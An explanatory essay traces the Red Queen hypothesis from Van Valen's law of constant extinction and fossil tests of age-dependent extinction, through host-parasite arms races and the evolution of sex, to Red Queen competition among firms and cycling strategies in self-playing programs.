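# The Red Queen race: from evolutionary biology to AI competition

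## Van Valen's law of constant extinction and the Red Queen hypothesis

Leigh Van Valen, a biologist at the University of Chicago, proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973 to explain why species keep dying out even though natural selection keeps adapting them to their surroundings. He argued that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also adapting, so conditions keep getting worse for each of them. A species therefore has to keep adapting just to hold its place. People in other fields now speak of a "Red Queen race" when competitors must keep improving to stay level with each other, as happens among businesses, between computer attackers and defenders, and lately among companies developing artificial intelligence.

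The Red Queen hypothesis is named after a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871). Alice and the Red Queen run until Alice is out of breath, but when they stop they are still under the tree where they began. Alice objects that in her country such a run would have got them somewhere else. The Queen replies that in hers, "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place."

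Solé (2022) recounts in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* that several leading journals, including *Nature*, rejected Van Valen's paper. Van Valen then founded his own journal, *Evolutionary Theory*, and "A New Evolutionary Law" took up the first thirty pages of its first issue.

### Counting extinctions by age

Van Valen wanted to show that a taxon (a named group such as a species, genus or family) becomes more likely to go extinct as it gets older, but according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*, he found that it does not. He used survivorship curves. For each larger group, he treated all its taxa as if they had originated at the same time, counted how many lasted at least one million years, at least two million, and so on, and plotted the logarithm of that number against age. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis*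 (2010) describes six and a half pages of these plots, and uminomae's *新しい進化の法則*, a set of Japanese reading notes on the paper, gives the number of taxa plotted as over 25,000. Most of the curves were roughly straight lines.

To see why a straight line matters, suppose that a group loses a fixed fraction λ of its surviving members per million years. If N is the number still alive at age t, then dN/dt = −λN, and the solution is

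N(t) = N₀·e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number at the start. Taking logarithms gives ln N = ln N₀ − λt, a straight line with slope −λ. Half the taxa are gone after a time ln 2/λ, exactly as with radioactive atoms. With λ = 0.1 per million years and 1,000 species, about 368 remain after 10 million years, 135 after 20 and 50 after 30. Each stretch of ten million years removes 63% of whatever was left when it began. The half-life is 6.9 million years, and a species that has already lasted 20 million years can expect to last another ten million on average, the same as a brand new one.

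The curve would steepen with age if older taxa were at higher risk of extinction, and flatten if younger ones were. Van Valen found that most curves did neither, and concluded that within a group of ecologically similar taxa, the chance of extinction does not depend on age. This is the law of constant extinction. It is restricted to ecologically similar taxa because extinction rates differ a good deal between groups (early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones).

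Under Van Valen's law, extinction risk does not depend on a species' age, but it can still change over geological time. A mass extinction, for example, can be consistent with the law if it affects old and young species equally. Solé illustrates the law by citing evidence that modern mammal species are as likely to go extinct as their ancestors were 200 million years ago, but this evidence compares species from different dates, not species of different ages. If each new species started out a little tougher than its predecessors and then never changed, risk would be independent of age but would still decline over geological time.

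### From the law to the Red Queen

Van Valen's reasoning from the straight lines to the Red Queen goes roughly like this:

1. Within an ecologically similar group, extinction risk does not fall with age.
2. Species do adapt, and adaptation ought to lower their risk.
3. So something must offset the benefit of adaptation.
4. That something is the adaptation of other species, which compete for a limited supply of resources, so that what one gains the rest lose.

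A contest like this is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain equals the others' total loss. Because each species' improvement harms other species, the process can continue without any change in climate or geology. Van Valen called it a new way of looking at the world, "one with which I am not yet comfortable."

Van Valen's data don't establish that rivals offset adaptation. Random shocks from outside would also produce straight lines, provided they struck old and young species alike. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, simulated this case as a baseline. At each point in the fossil record, they removed as many marine genera as had actually disappeared, but chose them at random from those then living. A genus's chance of survival didn't depend on its age, even though the simulation included neither rivals nor adaptation.

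Van Valen anticipated something like this. He noted that extinction is random with respect to age but not ecology, so a single random process can't be acting uniformly on all groups. That is true, but groups may differ in how well they withstand the same droughts and cold spells. He also argued that the organisms themselves link one shock to the next. Species vulnerable to a certain kind of disturbance are already gone if it soon returns, and they accumulate again if it stays away for long. This could explain why extinction rates stay near a steady average, but the argument applies equally to droughts and predators.

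The argument for the Red Queen depends on the assumption that adaptation protects species against whatever drives them extinct. If most species go extinct from causes that their everyday adaptations do nothing about, adaptation doesn't lower their risk of extinction, so there is no benefit to offset and the argument fails.

### How exact must the balance be?

The British biologist John Maynard Smith showed in 1976 that, even if rivals are responsible, constant extinction follows only if the zero-sum condition holds strictly. His analysis used lag load, which Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, describe as the distance between a species and the best-adapted state it could reach in its present environment, given enough time. The larger the lag, the faster the species evolves to close it, but other species are also evolving, which changes what the best-adapted state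 is.

A simplified model shows why the balance has to be exact. Let L be the average lag, k the fraction of it that selection alone would close per unit of time, and b the total lag that one unit of progress by one species adds across all the others. Then L changes at the rate k(b − 1)L. If b is exactly 1, the average lag stays constant and every species keeps evolving. If b is 0.9, and selection alone would close a tenth of the lag per thousand years, the lag halves about every 69,000 years. That is short compared with a species lifetime of millions of years, so evolution slows to a halt. If b is 1.1, the lag grows without limit.

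In 1984 Nils Stenseth and Maynard Smith built a fuller model with two variables, the average lag and the number of species, so that extinction and the formation of new species could feed back on the contest. In this model, evolution can continue forever in an unchanging physical environment if the average lag settles above zero, with rivals' evolution increasing the lag as fast as selection reduces it. If selection reduces the lag faster than that, it shrinks to zero and evolution stops until a change in the physical environment creates a new lag. Which outcome occurs depends on the model's parameter values, which can't be derived from the mathematics alone.

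In the endless case, Stenseth and Maynard Smith also assumed that the best possible state is an extreme that species always approach but never reach. In 1987, Michael Rosenzweig and colleagues instead treated the optimum as a compromise between competing demands. A thicker shell, for example, makes an animal slower. Species do reach this kind of optimum, and selection then keeps them there until something outside disturbs the whole system. Whether the race ever stops therefore depends partly on whether the trait has a ceiling.

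Van Valen defended the zero-sum premise as an approximation, based on competition for energy. In a forest, light that one plant absorbs is lost to all the others, and a carbon compound that one animal burns is lost to the rest. *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy* (1980) def, accordingly, defines the hypothesis as the claim that a change in one species' control of energy brings an equal and opposite net change in all the species it interacts with, taken together. Van Valen admitted that great extinction crises and the first colonisation of a new habitat fall partly outside the rule, and that in extreme habitats a species may be struggling only against physical conditions. He still thought the constraint a realistic idealisation, and for ecology it may well be. But an approximate balance isn't enough to produce the constant rates he wanted to explain, at least in Maynard Smith's version,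 where a ten per cent shortfall eventually stops the race.

### Vermeij and Roopnarine's case for retirement

The palaeontologists Geerat Vermeij and Peter Roopnarine go much further and recommend easing the Red Queen "into retirement". They accept that enemies matter, and Vermeij's own theory of escalation gives enemies a leading role in adaptation. But they argue that the Red Queen requires adaptation to be continuous, rivals to be important causes of extinction, and resources to be fixed, and they reject all three.

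They question continuous adaptation by pointing to the fossil record, where species often stay much the same for tens of thousands to millions of years. Living species also get by in conditions that are far from ideal. Hermit crabs typically occupy shells too small for them to produce the most eggs, and mussels grow faster and larger below the tidal zone, where predators keep them rare. If a merely adequate design works across a wide range of conditions, a species need not evolve in response to a rival's improvement.

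The evidence that species drive each other extinct comes mostly from islands and lakes where people have introduced new ones. On continents and in the oceans, introduced species have rarely if ever driven a native species extinct. Harmed native species usually retreat to a refuge where the new enemy is absent or ineffective. This is a strong point, but perhaps slightly weaker than it looks, because biologists have only a few centuries of introductions to study. Vermeij and Roopnarine also grant that a species restricted to a refuge may in principle be more likely to die out later, from any cause.

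Vermeij and Roopnarine's objection to fixed resources is harder to assess. Phosphate, a nutrient that limits the growth of marine life, became almost seven times as concentrated in seawater between the earlier and later parts of the last 542 million years, and animals themselves increase the supply by burrowing and moving nutrients around. When the supply grows, competitors can all improve at once. But Van Valen had claimed only that available energy doesn't rise or fall indefinitely at any rate important to evolution, and that world photosynthesis has stayed constant to within a factor of ten. A slow sevenfold rise would be very small over the lifetime of one species. If the supply rises in sudden steps, as Vermeij and Roopnarine think, the zero-sum premise fails at each step but may hold approximately between steps.

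They also offer a simple game with three species. Each species has a single trait, and its effect on each of the other two is either positive (when its trait moves, theirs moves the same way) or negative (theirs moves the opposite way). Each of the six effects can have either sign, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible games. A game begins when one species' trait rises by one unit. At every later step, the change in each species' trait depends on the sum of the effects from the other two, given the direction in which their traits last moved. If all six effects are positive, all three traits rise forever, while if all six are negative, the traits soon rise and fall together with no long-term trend.

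All three species keep changing in a constant direction in only 3 of the 64 games. In eight others, two species change steadily while the one that started the game does not change. Vermeij and Roopnarine infer that fewer than 5% of three-species interactions would fit the Red Queen hypothesis.

This inference seems too quick. It gives every sign pattern equal weight, but in nature some patterns are surely much more common than others, and effects differ in strength. More importantly, the figure depends on treating back-and-forth change as a kind of stasis because its long-run average is zero, whereas Van Valen's own phrase was "a self-perpetuating fluctuation". In the published list of outcomes, all three traits oscillate forever in 37 of the 64 games, and another 3 games have steady directional change, so no species ever comes to rest in 40 games. All three traits stop changing in only 7.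 The game does show that mutual pressure among species rarely produces lasting *improvement*, which matters for anyone who wants to use the Red Queen as a theory of progress.

### Does risk really not depend on age?

All of this takes the law of constant extinction for granted. How good is the law?

A survivorship curve can look straight even when the taxa in a group have different extinction rates. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), Van Valen showed that mixing taxa with different constant rates produces a curve that starts steep and then flattens, because the taxa with high rates die out early and those with low rates make up the tail. In his simulations, though, the bend was hard to detect when the mixed groups were equally numerous and their rates differed by less than a factor of about three. He also thought it futile to test whether curves are exactly straight, since errors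 in the fossil data guarantee that they won't be. That is reasonable, but it means that only the size and direction of the departures are worth measuring.

In *Taxonomic survivorship curves and Van Valen's law* (1975), the palaeontologist David M. Raup pointed out that if species die out at a constant rate, genera and families should not. A genus usually starts with one species and may acquire more, and it disappears only when all of them have died out. If species split and die out at the same rate of 0.1 per million years, the standard formula for such branching processes gives the share of genera still alive after t million years as 1/(1 + 0.1t). Half of genera survive to 10 million years and a third to 20 million, compared with 37% and 14% of single species. A genus's risk of extinction per million years therefore halves over its first 10 million years, even though the risk to each species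 stays the same. Van Valen reported straight survivorship lines for genera and families as well as for species, but the lines for genera and families are not the same kind of evidence for constant extinction as those for species.

More recent tests mostly go against the law. Silvestro, Castiglione and colleagues (2019), in *A 450 million years long latitudinal gradient in age-dependent extinction*, trained a neural network to estimate how extinction risk changes with a species' age, and applied it to 21 groups of marine invertebrates. Risk fell significantly with age in more than 90% of cases, with most species dying out soon after they appeared. The pattern remained after accounting for mass extinctions and was stronger towards the Equator.

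In *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays* (2025), a study led from the University of Zurich, Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues analysed over 20,000 fossil occurrences of modern sharks and rays and their extinct relatives from the past 145 million years. For each of ten intervals, they estimated a number that describes how extinction risk changes with a species' age. It equals 1 when risk is independent of age, is smaller when young species are more at risk, and is larger when old ones are. They found values below 1 in all ten intervals, though five also had a second component in which risk was constant or rose with age. A species half a million years old had about three times the extinction risk of one aged 4.7 million years, and the risk roughly halved again by 13.9 million years.

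The shark evidence is less decisive than that sounds. Some species are known from a single find, so their recorded lifespan is close to zero whether they died out young or were just rare. When Kocáková and colleagues left these species out, eight of the ten intervals showed a mixture of falling and rising risk, one showed a mixture of constant and rising risk, and one showed no effect of age. Using an older statistical method, they found rising risk in all three intervals they tested, which they attribute to the method's handling of imprecise dates. In a much simpler regression, however, risk fell with age in 22 of 30 geological stages, significantly so in 12, and did not rise significantly in any.

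Results for other groups vary. Kocáková and colleagues note that earlier researchers found extinction risk rising with age in trilobites and North American mammals, and falling with age in ammonoids and mammalian carnivores. For dinosaurs, *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports no effect of age over the whole Late Cretaceous, but a higher risk for old species during its last ten million years. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports a similar pattern for insects. Old lineages fared worst in the end-Permian crisis, and age had no detectable effect in calmer times, though the estimates for those times are too imprecise to give the law much support.

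So the law looks false as a generalisation, but this doesn't mean that species get better at surviving as they age. Tikhonov and colleagues gave each simulated genus a fixed "toughness". At each extinction event, they multiplied it by a random luck factor and removed the lowest-scoring genera, matching the number lost in the fossil record. Fragile genera tended to die out early, so the survivors were tougher on average, though none had changed. The model had one adjustable number, for the importance of luck, and reproduced real survival rates with a correlation of 0.95. Letting toughness grow or decline with age did not measurably improve the results. The model applies Van Valen's own point about mixed groups to the whole marine record. The same point may well apply to sharks and rays, which range from plankton-eaters to top predators and hardly form the ecologically similar group that his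 law requires.

### The hypothesis without the law

Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis to explain the law of constant extinction. If the law fails, the hypothesis no longer needs a force that cancels adaptation exactly, so it can drop the strict zero-sum condition, which was the least plausible part of the argument. The weaker claim, that other species' adaptation cancels some of what a species gains, could still be true. Falling extinction risk is compatible with this claim, since each lineage might be adapting without any net gain while the slower ones die out, but it isn't evidence for it, and the toughness model fits the curves without any competition between genera.

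Biologists have, in any case, long since taken the idea beyond extinction counts. Geneticists, for example, used the notion of a constantly changing environment to explain why sex evolved. Even Vermeij and Roopnarine allow that species may run in place for a while when two of them adapt closely to each other, as a host and its parasite do. Biologists can observe such pairs responding to each other, sometimes in the laboratory, instead of inferring the contest from extinction dates.

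## The biological evidence on arms races, parasites and climate

Biologists use the Red Queen's name for at least three claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others:

- Enemies push each other's traits in a consistent direction, as when crabs evolve stronger claws and snails thicker shells. To show an arms race like this, biologists need evidence that each side changes in response to the other, and that later forms outperform earlier ones.
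- Parasites adapt to whichever host types are common, so rare types have an advantage until they become common in turn. Some biologists think this is why most animals and plants reproduce sexually. If so, common types should suffer most, and sex should lose its advantage when the parasites stop evolving.
- Rival species, more than climate, determine when species form and die out over millions of years. In that case, the fossil record should show rates of speciation and extinction following the number of rivals more closely than they follow temperature.

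Experimenters can tell arms races from cycles by exposing hosts to parasites from the hosts' past and future. In an arms race, future parasites should infect the most hosts and past parasites the fewest. In a cycle, where host types rise and fall in turn, parasites should do best against hosts from roughly their own time. In 2002 Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey tried this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that attacks it. Viruses from slightly earlier in the experiment infected the bacteria less well than viruses from the same time, and viruses from slightly later infected them better, as expected in an arms race.

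### Arms races

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the zoologists Dawkins and Krebs described how an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, meaning the conditions that make some variants spread more than others. The second lineage evolves a counter-adaptation, and if this happens in both directions, the result may be runaway escalation. In a passage quoted in Wadhawan's *Evolutionary arms races and life* (2013), they explain why this should give evolution a direction. An evolving enemy keeps pushing a species the same way, whereas a change in climate pushes it one way for a while, and the next change is as likely to reverse the push as to continue it.

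Dawkins and Krebs did not expect much of an arms race between species that compete for the same resources, because competitors tend to evolve apart. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point and adds that selection weakens as competitors diverge. This is a problem for Van Valen's argument, because his zero-sum premise was about competition for energy. Endless mutual adaptation is more likely when one species lives off the other.

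Even then, the two sides may not be under equal pressure. Dawkins and Krebs borrowed Aesop's remark that the rabbit runs faster than the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. They inferred what is called the life-dinner principle, that selection should be stronger on prey than on predators, so prey tend to stay ahead.

The principle compares what each animal stands to lose in one chase, but selection also depends on how often chases decide the animal's fate. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, worked this out in a model where an attack succeeds with probability p. They measured selection by the proportional gain in lifespan from a small improvement in p (a fall for prey, a rise for predators). Their formulas simplify to:

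selection on prey = (share of prey deaths caused by the predator) / p

selection on predators = (share of predator deaths caused by failed hunting) / p

If foxes kill a fifth of rabbits, and two-fifths of foxes die because they fail to catch prey, selection is twice as strong on the foxes, even though a rabbit has far more to lose in any one chase. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so an individual rabbit may seldom meet a fox. Dawkins later called this the rare-enemy principle, and in the model it easily outweighs the life-dinner principle.

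McLean and colleagues then let running speed evolve. In many cases both species keep getting faster at the same rate, and the proportion of successful attacks settles at a constant value. This is a nearly pure Red Queen race, because absolute performance rises while relative performance stays the same. But speed has no drawbacks in the model, so nothing stops either species from getting faster.

Real animals must divert resources to their weapons and defences. Dawkins and Krebs listed four ways an arms race can turn out. One side may drive the other extinct. One side may reach its optimum and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a local optimum, as flowers and bees perhaps have. Or the race may cycle without reaching a stable end.

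Brockhurst and colleagues describe a longer experiment with the bacterium and virus that Buckling and Rainey used. Bacterial resistance and viral infectivity both escalated at first. The race then turned into a cycle, in which new types of bacteria and virus kept replacing old ones but neither resistance nor infectivity increased further. The likely reason is that resistance reduced the bacteria's fitness in other respects, and these losses accumulated until the bacteria could no longer respond to selection for more resistance. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces fitness more, the same two species cycled from the start.

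#### Escalation without coevolution

Vermeij's theory of escalation doesn't require enemies to respond to each other equally. Over the past few hundred million years, shell-crushing crabs and fishes became more powerful, and snails with thick shells, narrow openings or spines became more common. Many fossil shells have healed breaks from attacks that the snail survived. These scars matter to the argument because armour can spread only if some of the attacked animals live to reproduce.

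Snails may have done little to make crabs stronger, though. A crab that fails to open a shell can look for another, but a crab that loses a fight with a rival or a larger predator may lose its food or its life. In Vermeij's account, species adapt mainly to their enemies, and a snail is usually little threat to a crab. So a fossil series of thickening shells is evidence of escalation, but it is evidence of coevolution only if the thicker shells also caused crabs to evolve.

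Mutual adaptation is more plausible when the prey can hurt the predator. Rough-skinned newts contain tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison, and the garter snakes that eat them have evolved resistance to it. Brockhurst and colleagues cite this as a natural example of escalation and note that dangerous prey should make selection on predator and prey more equal. But toxicity and resistance don't match in every population, which may mean that some of these races have already begun to reverse.

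### Parasites and the cost of sex

Most complex organisms have sex at least occasionally, although *The Evolutionary Enigma of Sex* (Otto, 2009) describes several costs of sex. The best known is the cost of males. A female who reproduces alone has only daughters, while a sexual female with the same number of offspring has about half as many daughters, and her sons cannot produce offspring by themselves. *Sexual reproduction as an adaptation to resist parasites* (Hamilton, Axelrod and Tanese, 1990) points out that sex therefore needs to bring an advantage of up to twofold if males give little or no help. An asexual clone that starts as one individual in a thousand and doubles relative to the rest of the population each generation makes up about half the population after ten generations.

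John Jaenike in 1978 and William Hamilton in 1980 proposed that parasites prevent this. Van Valen had made no such claim. Graham Bell gave the parasite theory the Red Queen's name in 1982.

Suppose that hosts come in two types, A and B, and that each strain of parasite can infect only one of them. When most hosts are A, the strain that infects A spreads. A hosts then do worse than B hosts, so B becomes common, which favours the other strain. Both populations keep cycling, with the parasites lagging behind the hosts. Biologists call this fluctuating selection. Neither host type has a lasting advantage, and hosts in the hundredth cycle may be no tougher than those in the first.

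Members of a successful clone are all the same type, so that type soon becomes common and parasites adapt to it. Sexual parents shuffle their genes and produce some offspring with rare combinations that current parasites infect poorly. However, the biologist Curtis Lively stresses in *The Ecological Hypotheses* (2024) that parasites select against common types, not against asexual reproduction itself. If new clones arise often enough, a varied collection of them could be as well protected as a sexual population without producing males.

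The parasites also have to do a lot of harm. Let v be the fraction of its offspring that an infected host loses. In the best case for sex, parasites infect every member of the clone and no sexual hosts. The clone then produces 2(1 − v) offspring for every one that the sexual population produces. The sexual population can match or outproduce the clone only if v is at least a half, and v has to be higher still if some sexual hosts get infected too.

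#### Worms and bacteria

Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Running with the Red Queen*, tested the theory with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm whose hermaphrodites can fertilise themselves or mate with males. They bred some populations that could only self-fertilise, some that could only mate with another worm (outcrossing), and some that could do both. For thirty generations they kept populations of each kind with no parasite, with a fixed strain of the deadly bacterium *Serratia marcescens*, or with *Serratia* that could evolve. They took the evolving bacteria for each new round from worms that had died within 24 hours of exposure, which selected for more infectious bacteria.

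All the self-fertilising populations exposed to evolving bacteria went extinct within twenty generations. No other population went extinct. Among worms that could either self-fertilise or outcross, the rate of outcrossing rose from 20% to over 70% in the first eight generations, whether or not the bacteria were evolving. It then stayed high in the worms exposed to evolving bacteria, but in those exposed to the fixed strain it fell back to the level of the unexposed worms. This suggests that a dangerous parasite favours sex only briefly, until the hosts have adapted to it, unless the parasite keeps evolving.

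The worms that could either self-fertilize or outcross also roughly kept pace with the bacteria. By the end, they died from their current bacteria about as often as their ancestors had died from the original strain. When Morran and colleagues exposed those ancestors to the new bacteria, they died more often. The populations that could only outcross finished with lower mortality than they had started with.

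The experiment doesn't establish that the advantage came from being rare. The bacteria became deadlier to the ancestral worms, as they would in an arms race, and sex can speed up adaptation in an arms race too. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) used a similar design in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, and they acknowledge that the form of selection in their experiments is still unclear.

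#### Water fleas from the mud

The best-known evidence for cycles in nature comes from a shallow pond in Belgium. Water fleas (*Daphnia magna*) and a bacterium that sterilises them, *Pasteuria ramosa*, both leave dormant stages in the sediment. In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues cut two cores into layers that each covered two to four years and revived the animals and parasites. They then exposed water fleas to parasites from their own layer, the older layer below and the newer layer above. Parasites from the same layer infected 65% of the water fleas on average, compared with 55% for those from the older layer and 57% for those from the newer one.

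If the parasites had simply been improving, future parasites would have done best. The differences are small, though, and the overall effect was only just significant. It was clearer in the core from which Decaestecker and colleagues had revived three parasite samples per layer, and was not significant in the other, where they had only one per layer. The thickness of the layers also matters, because each contains many generations. In a simulation the team fitted to this system, the most infectious parasites came from slightly in the hosts' future, and parasites of the same age as the hosts were the most infectious only when results were averaged over many generations.

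Infectivity showed no trend across the decades of sediment, but the parasite came to produce more spores and do more damage to its hosts' fertility. So one trait seems to have fluctuated while another escalated in the same pond over the same period.

More recent work on the same two species supports the matching that the theory assumes. *Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic* (2025) describes lines of water fleas as either completely resistant or completely susceptible to a given strain. It also reports, from ten years of field data, that susceptibility falls each summer and returns each spring. The summer decline is evolution under pressure from parasites. The return in spring is weaker evidence for the Red Queen, because the winter lapse in the epidemic could cause it without any change in the parasite.

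#### How often do parasites favour sex?

The main objection to the Red Queen explanation of sex is theoretical. Otto and Nuismer (2004), in *Species interactions and the evolution of sex*, modelled a wide range of species interactions and found that they typically select against sex. A parent that has survived to reproduce has a combination of genes that worked, and sex breaks it up. This helps only if parasites begin to select against the old combination quickly enough and strongly enough. Otto and Nuismer concluded that earlier supporters had considered too narrow a range of conditions, and that the Red Queen alone can't explain why sex is so common.

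Slowinski and colleagues found a similar limit in the laboratory. They put about 50 worms capable of self-fertilising among 950 that could only outcross, and followed them for 24 generations with four strains of *Serratia*. Self-fertilisation spread in every case except where the worms were evolving alongside one of the two most virulent strains. The 2011 experiment used one of these two, a strain that kills around 90% of worms, but theory predicts that many parasites in nature are much milder.

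*Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing* (Masri, Schulte and colleagues, 2013) reports two coevolution experiments with the same worm and a different bacterium. Outcrossing males became less common because the parasite harmed males more.

Defenders reply that parasites need not explain sex on their own. Clones also accumulate harmful mutations, which sex helps to remove, and the two disadvantages together could eliminate a clone that would survive either one. Slowinski and colleagues add that most hosts carry several parasites at once, which may favour sex even if each is fairly mild. This seems a reasonable answer, and there is field evidence that parasites matter. In New Zealand, sexual reproduction is more common in snail populations with more parasitic worms. But this reply also weakens the original claim, because it makes parasites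 one of several factors that explain sex.

### Rivals or climate

Contests between hosts and parasites can apparently outlast large changes in climate. Dieter Ebert's group at the University of Basel found highly variable immune genes in the same parts of the genome in three water flea species that separated at least 15 million years ago, according to The Microbiologist. Ebert infers that the fleas' coevolution with the parasite *Pasteuria* began before the species separated and has continued without a break, through temperature swings of more than 10 degrees, because the variants would soon have disappeared if selection had stopped. But the contest has largely recycled old variants, and the findings don't show that such contests create new species or drive old ones extinct.

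The palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky introduced the Court Jester hypothesis in 1999. It holds that the major changes in life are mostly started by changes in the physical environment, such as shifts in climate, the movement of continents and asteroid impacts, rather than by interactions between species. These events affect species regardless of how well they have been competing with each other. Barnosky used the name for a family of hypotheses, including the outcome in Stenseth and Maynard Smith's model where evolution stops until the physical environment changes. He also allowed that the Red Queen and Court Jester hypotheses might both be right at different scales.

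Michael Benton developed that suggestion in 2009, proposing that competition and predation shape life locally and over short periods, while climate, oceans and geology shape it across regions and over thousands to millions of years. This would explain why researchers who study ponds tend to find support for the Red Queen, while those who study fossils tend to find it for the Jester. But local contests could also have large-scale effects if they keep favouring the same side, so the division needs testing against the fossil record.

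In 2013, Tiago Quental and Charles Marshall studied 19 groups of land mammals that were all extinct or in decline. They found that extinction rates had risen and the rate at which new species formed had dropped, and that the two changes contributed about equally to the declines. Chance alone can eventually wipe out a group, but it was not enough to explain these declines. Quental and Marshall described the groups as losing to the Red Queen, meaning that they failed to keep up with a deteriorating environment.

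That supports Van Valen's idea that conditions get worse for a group, but not his explanation of why. A drying climate can ruin a group's environment just as a better competitor can, and the declining rates look the same either way. The toughness model of Tikhonov and colleagues has the same problem, as it does not specify what killed the extinct genera.

A better test compares rates of extinction and new species formation with both competition and climate. In 2015 Daniele Silvestro, Alexandre Antonelli and colleagues did this for the North American dog family, two of whose three subfamilies are extinct. They found that competition from other carnivores, including cats, had raised extinction and suppressed the formation of new species in the two extinct subfamilies, and that it mattered more than climate change. The effect spanned a continent and millions of years, a scale at which Benton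 expected climate to dominate. The method matches rates to the number of competing species through time, so it can't rule out some unmeasured change that helped cats and hurt dogs. Still, it tests Van Valen's claim much more directly than survivorship curves do.

Results differ in other groups. Santiago Claramunt and Joel Cracraft reported in 2015 that birds diversified faster when the world cooled, perhaps because cooling broke up tropical forests and isolated the populations in them. In 2011 Thomas Ezard, Tracy Aze and colleagues analysed planktonic foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures with an exceptionally complete fossil record. They found that the formation of new species depended more on how many species already existed than on climate, while extinction depended more on climate. Van Valen had wanted to explain extinction by the effect of rival species, but in foraminifera, at least,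 rivals seem to matter less for extinction than climate does.

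## Red Queen competition among firms, self-playing programs and security systems

Researchers who study businesses and computer programs can record the competitors' moves, and with programs they can also make an old champion play again. This makes it easier to find out what continued competition achieves than it is with fossils. Competitors that never pull ahead of each other may still be gaining in absolute performance, meaning performance against a fixed standard. They may also be spending more and more effort just to hold their position, or cycling through strategies, each beating the last until an old one works again.

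### Banks, disk drives and price cuts

William Barnett and Morten Hansen applied the Red Queen to organisations in 1996. They argued that competition prompts a firm to search for improvements, and that a successful search makes it a stronger competitor. Its rivals then have to search too, and their improvements put pressure on the first firm again.

Red Queen competition can continue even if no firm is trying to be the best. In a later account, Barnett and David McKendrick assumed that managers look for improvements only when results fall below a level they find acceptable. Managers try small changes first and stop at the first one that works. A firm without rivals would soon stop searching, but when a firm has rivals, each improvement they find pushes its results down again.

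Barnett's model of the process gives the failure rate r of firm j as

r = r*·exp(αE + βS)

where r* is the firm's baseline failure rate, E is the amount of competition it has experienced, and S is the total experience of all its rivals. If Barnett is right, α is negative, because a firm's own experience protects it, and β is positive, because its rivals' experience endangers it.

Suppose that α is −0.1 and β is 0.01, and that every firm gains one unit of experience. A firm with ten rivals is exactly as likely to fail as before, although all eleven firms have become stronger competitors. With five rivals, its failure rate falls by about 5%, and with twenty it rises by about 11%. As in Maynard Smith's analysis of species, the two effects need not balance. Barnett's theory doesn't depend on a balance, since he wasn't trying to explain a constant failure rate.

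Barnett and Hansen tested the idea on the failure rates of banks in Illinois. Recent experience of competition made a bank less likely to fail, while experience from the more distant past made failure more likely. Barnett and Hansen call the latter effect a competency trap, in which an organisation keeps doing what worked against rivals it no longer faces. Banks that had faced many different cohorts of rivals also did worse, perhaps because what works against one generation of competitors makes it harder to deal with the next. A follow-up study of how banks were founded and grew covered the thousands of retail banks that operated in Illinois at any time from 1900 to 1993.

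Barnett and McKendrick acknowledge that competition could also leave stronger survivors without any learning, just by eliminating weak firms, as in the toughness model of fossil genera. But elimination alone doesn't easily explain why old competitive experience harms firms. A bank that survived fierce competition decades ago should still be strong, unless the market has changed so much that its old strengths no longer help.

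Barnett and McKendrick also studied makers of hard disk drives and found that large firms led in adopting new technology but did not become stronger competitors the way small firms did. They think size protected the large firms from competitive pressure, so those firms learned less from competing.

*The Red Queen effect* (Derfus, Maggitti and colleagues, 2008) examined more than 4,700 individual moves by firms, whereas the bank study inferred competition from failure rates. According to *Research by Curt Grimm and Ken Smith*, a summary from the University of Maryland's Smith School, the researchers searched almost 77,000 articles about the major competitors in 11 American industries for moves such as price changes, new products and expansions. They then counted the days until a rival reacted. A firm's own moves improved its performance, but they also prompted more and faster moves from rivals,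 which took away some of the gain.

How much a firm loses this way depends on its industry and market position. The Smith School advises more caution where a few firms dominate or sales are growing slowly, which is hard to reconcile with its quote from one of the researchers that it is "always better to act".

The summary also argues that competition leaves whole industries fitter, citing US airlines that became more efficient under pressure from Southwest. That may well be true, but the performance of individual firms is a poor measure of it. If every airline cuts its costs by a tenth and its fares by the same amount, no airline gains on the others, and the benefit goes to passengers. Whether a Red Queen race among firms is wasteful therefore depends partly on whether customers' gains are counted as well as firms'.

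### Winning every game without improving

Researchers can check programs directly for absolute progress, and they often find less than the game results suggest. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by finding whatever beats its predecessor. If the first version always plays rock, the second plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version wins every game against the one before, but the fourth is identical to the first. Against a fixed panel of one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player, every version gets one win, one loss and one draw.

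Relations in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are called intransitive. They are a common problem in self-play, where a program trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, and in coevolutionary algorithms, where two or more populations of programs evolve against each other. A constant win rate is no more informative about progress than a run of wins. If predators catch half of their prey in every generation, both sides may be improving at the same rate, both may be cycling through the same strategies, or neither may be changing meaningfully.

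Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a remedy in 1995. They kept the best individual from every generation and, at the end of the run, tested each one against its opponents' ancestors. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the fourth version beats the third, loses to the second and draws with the first, which reveals the cycle. A lineage that was really improving would beat old opponents at least as easily as recent ones. Buckling and Rainey applied similar reasoning to their bacteria and viruses.

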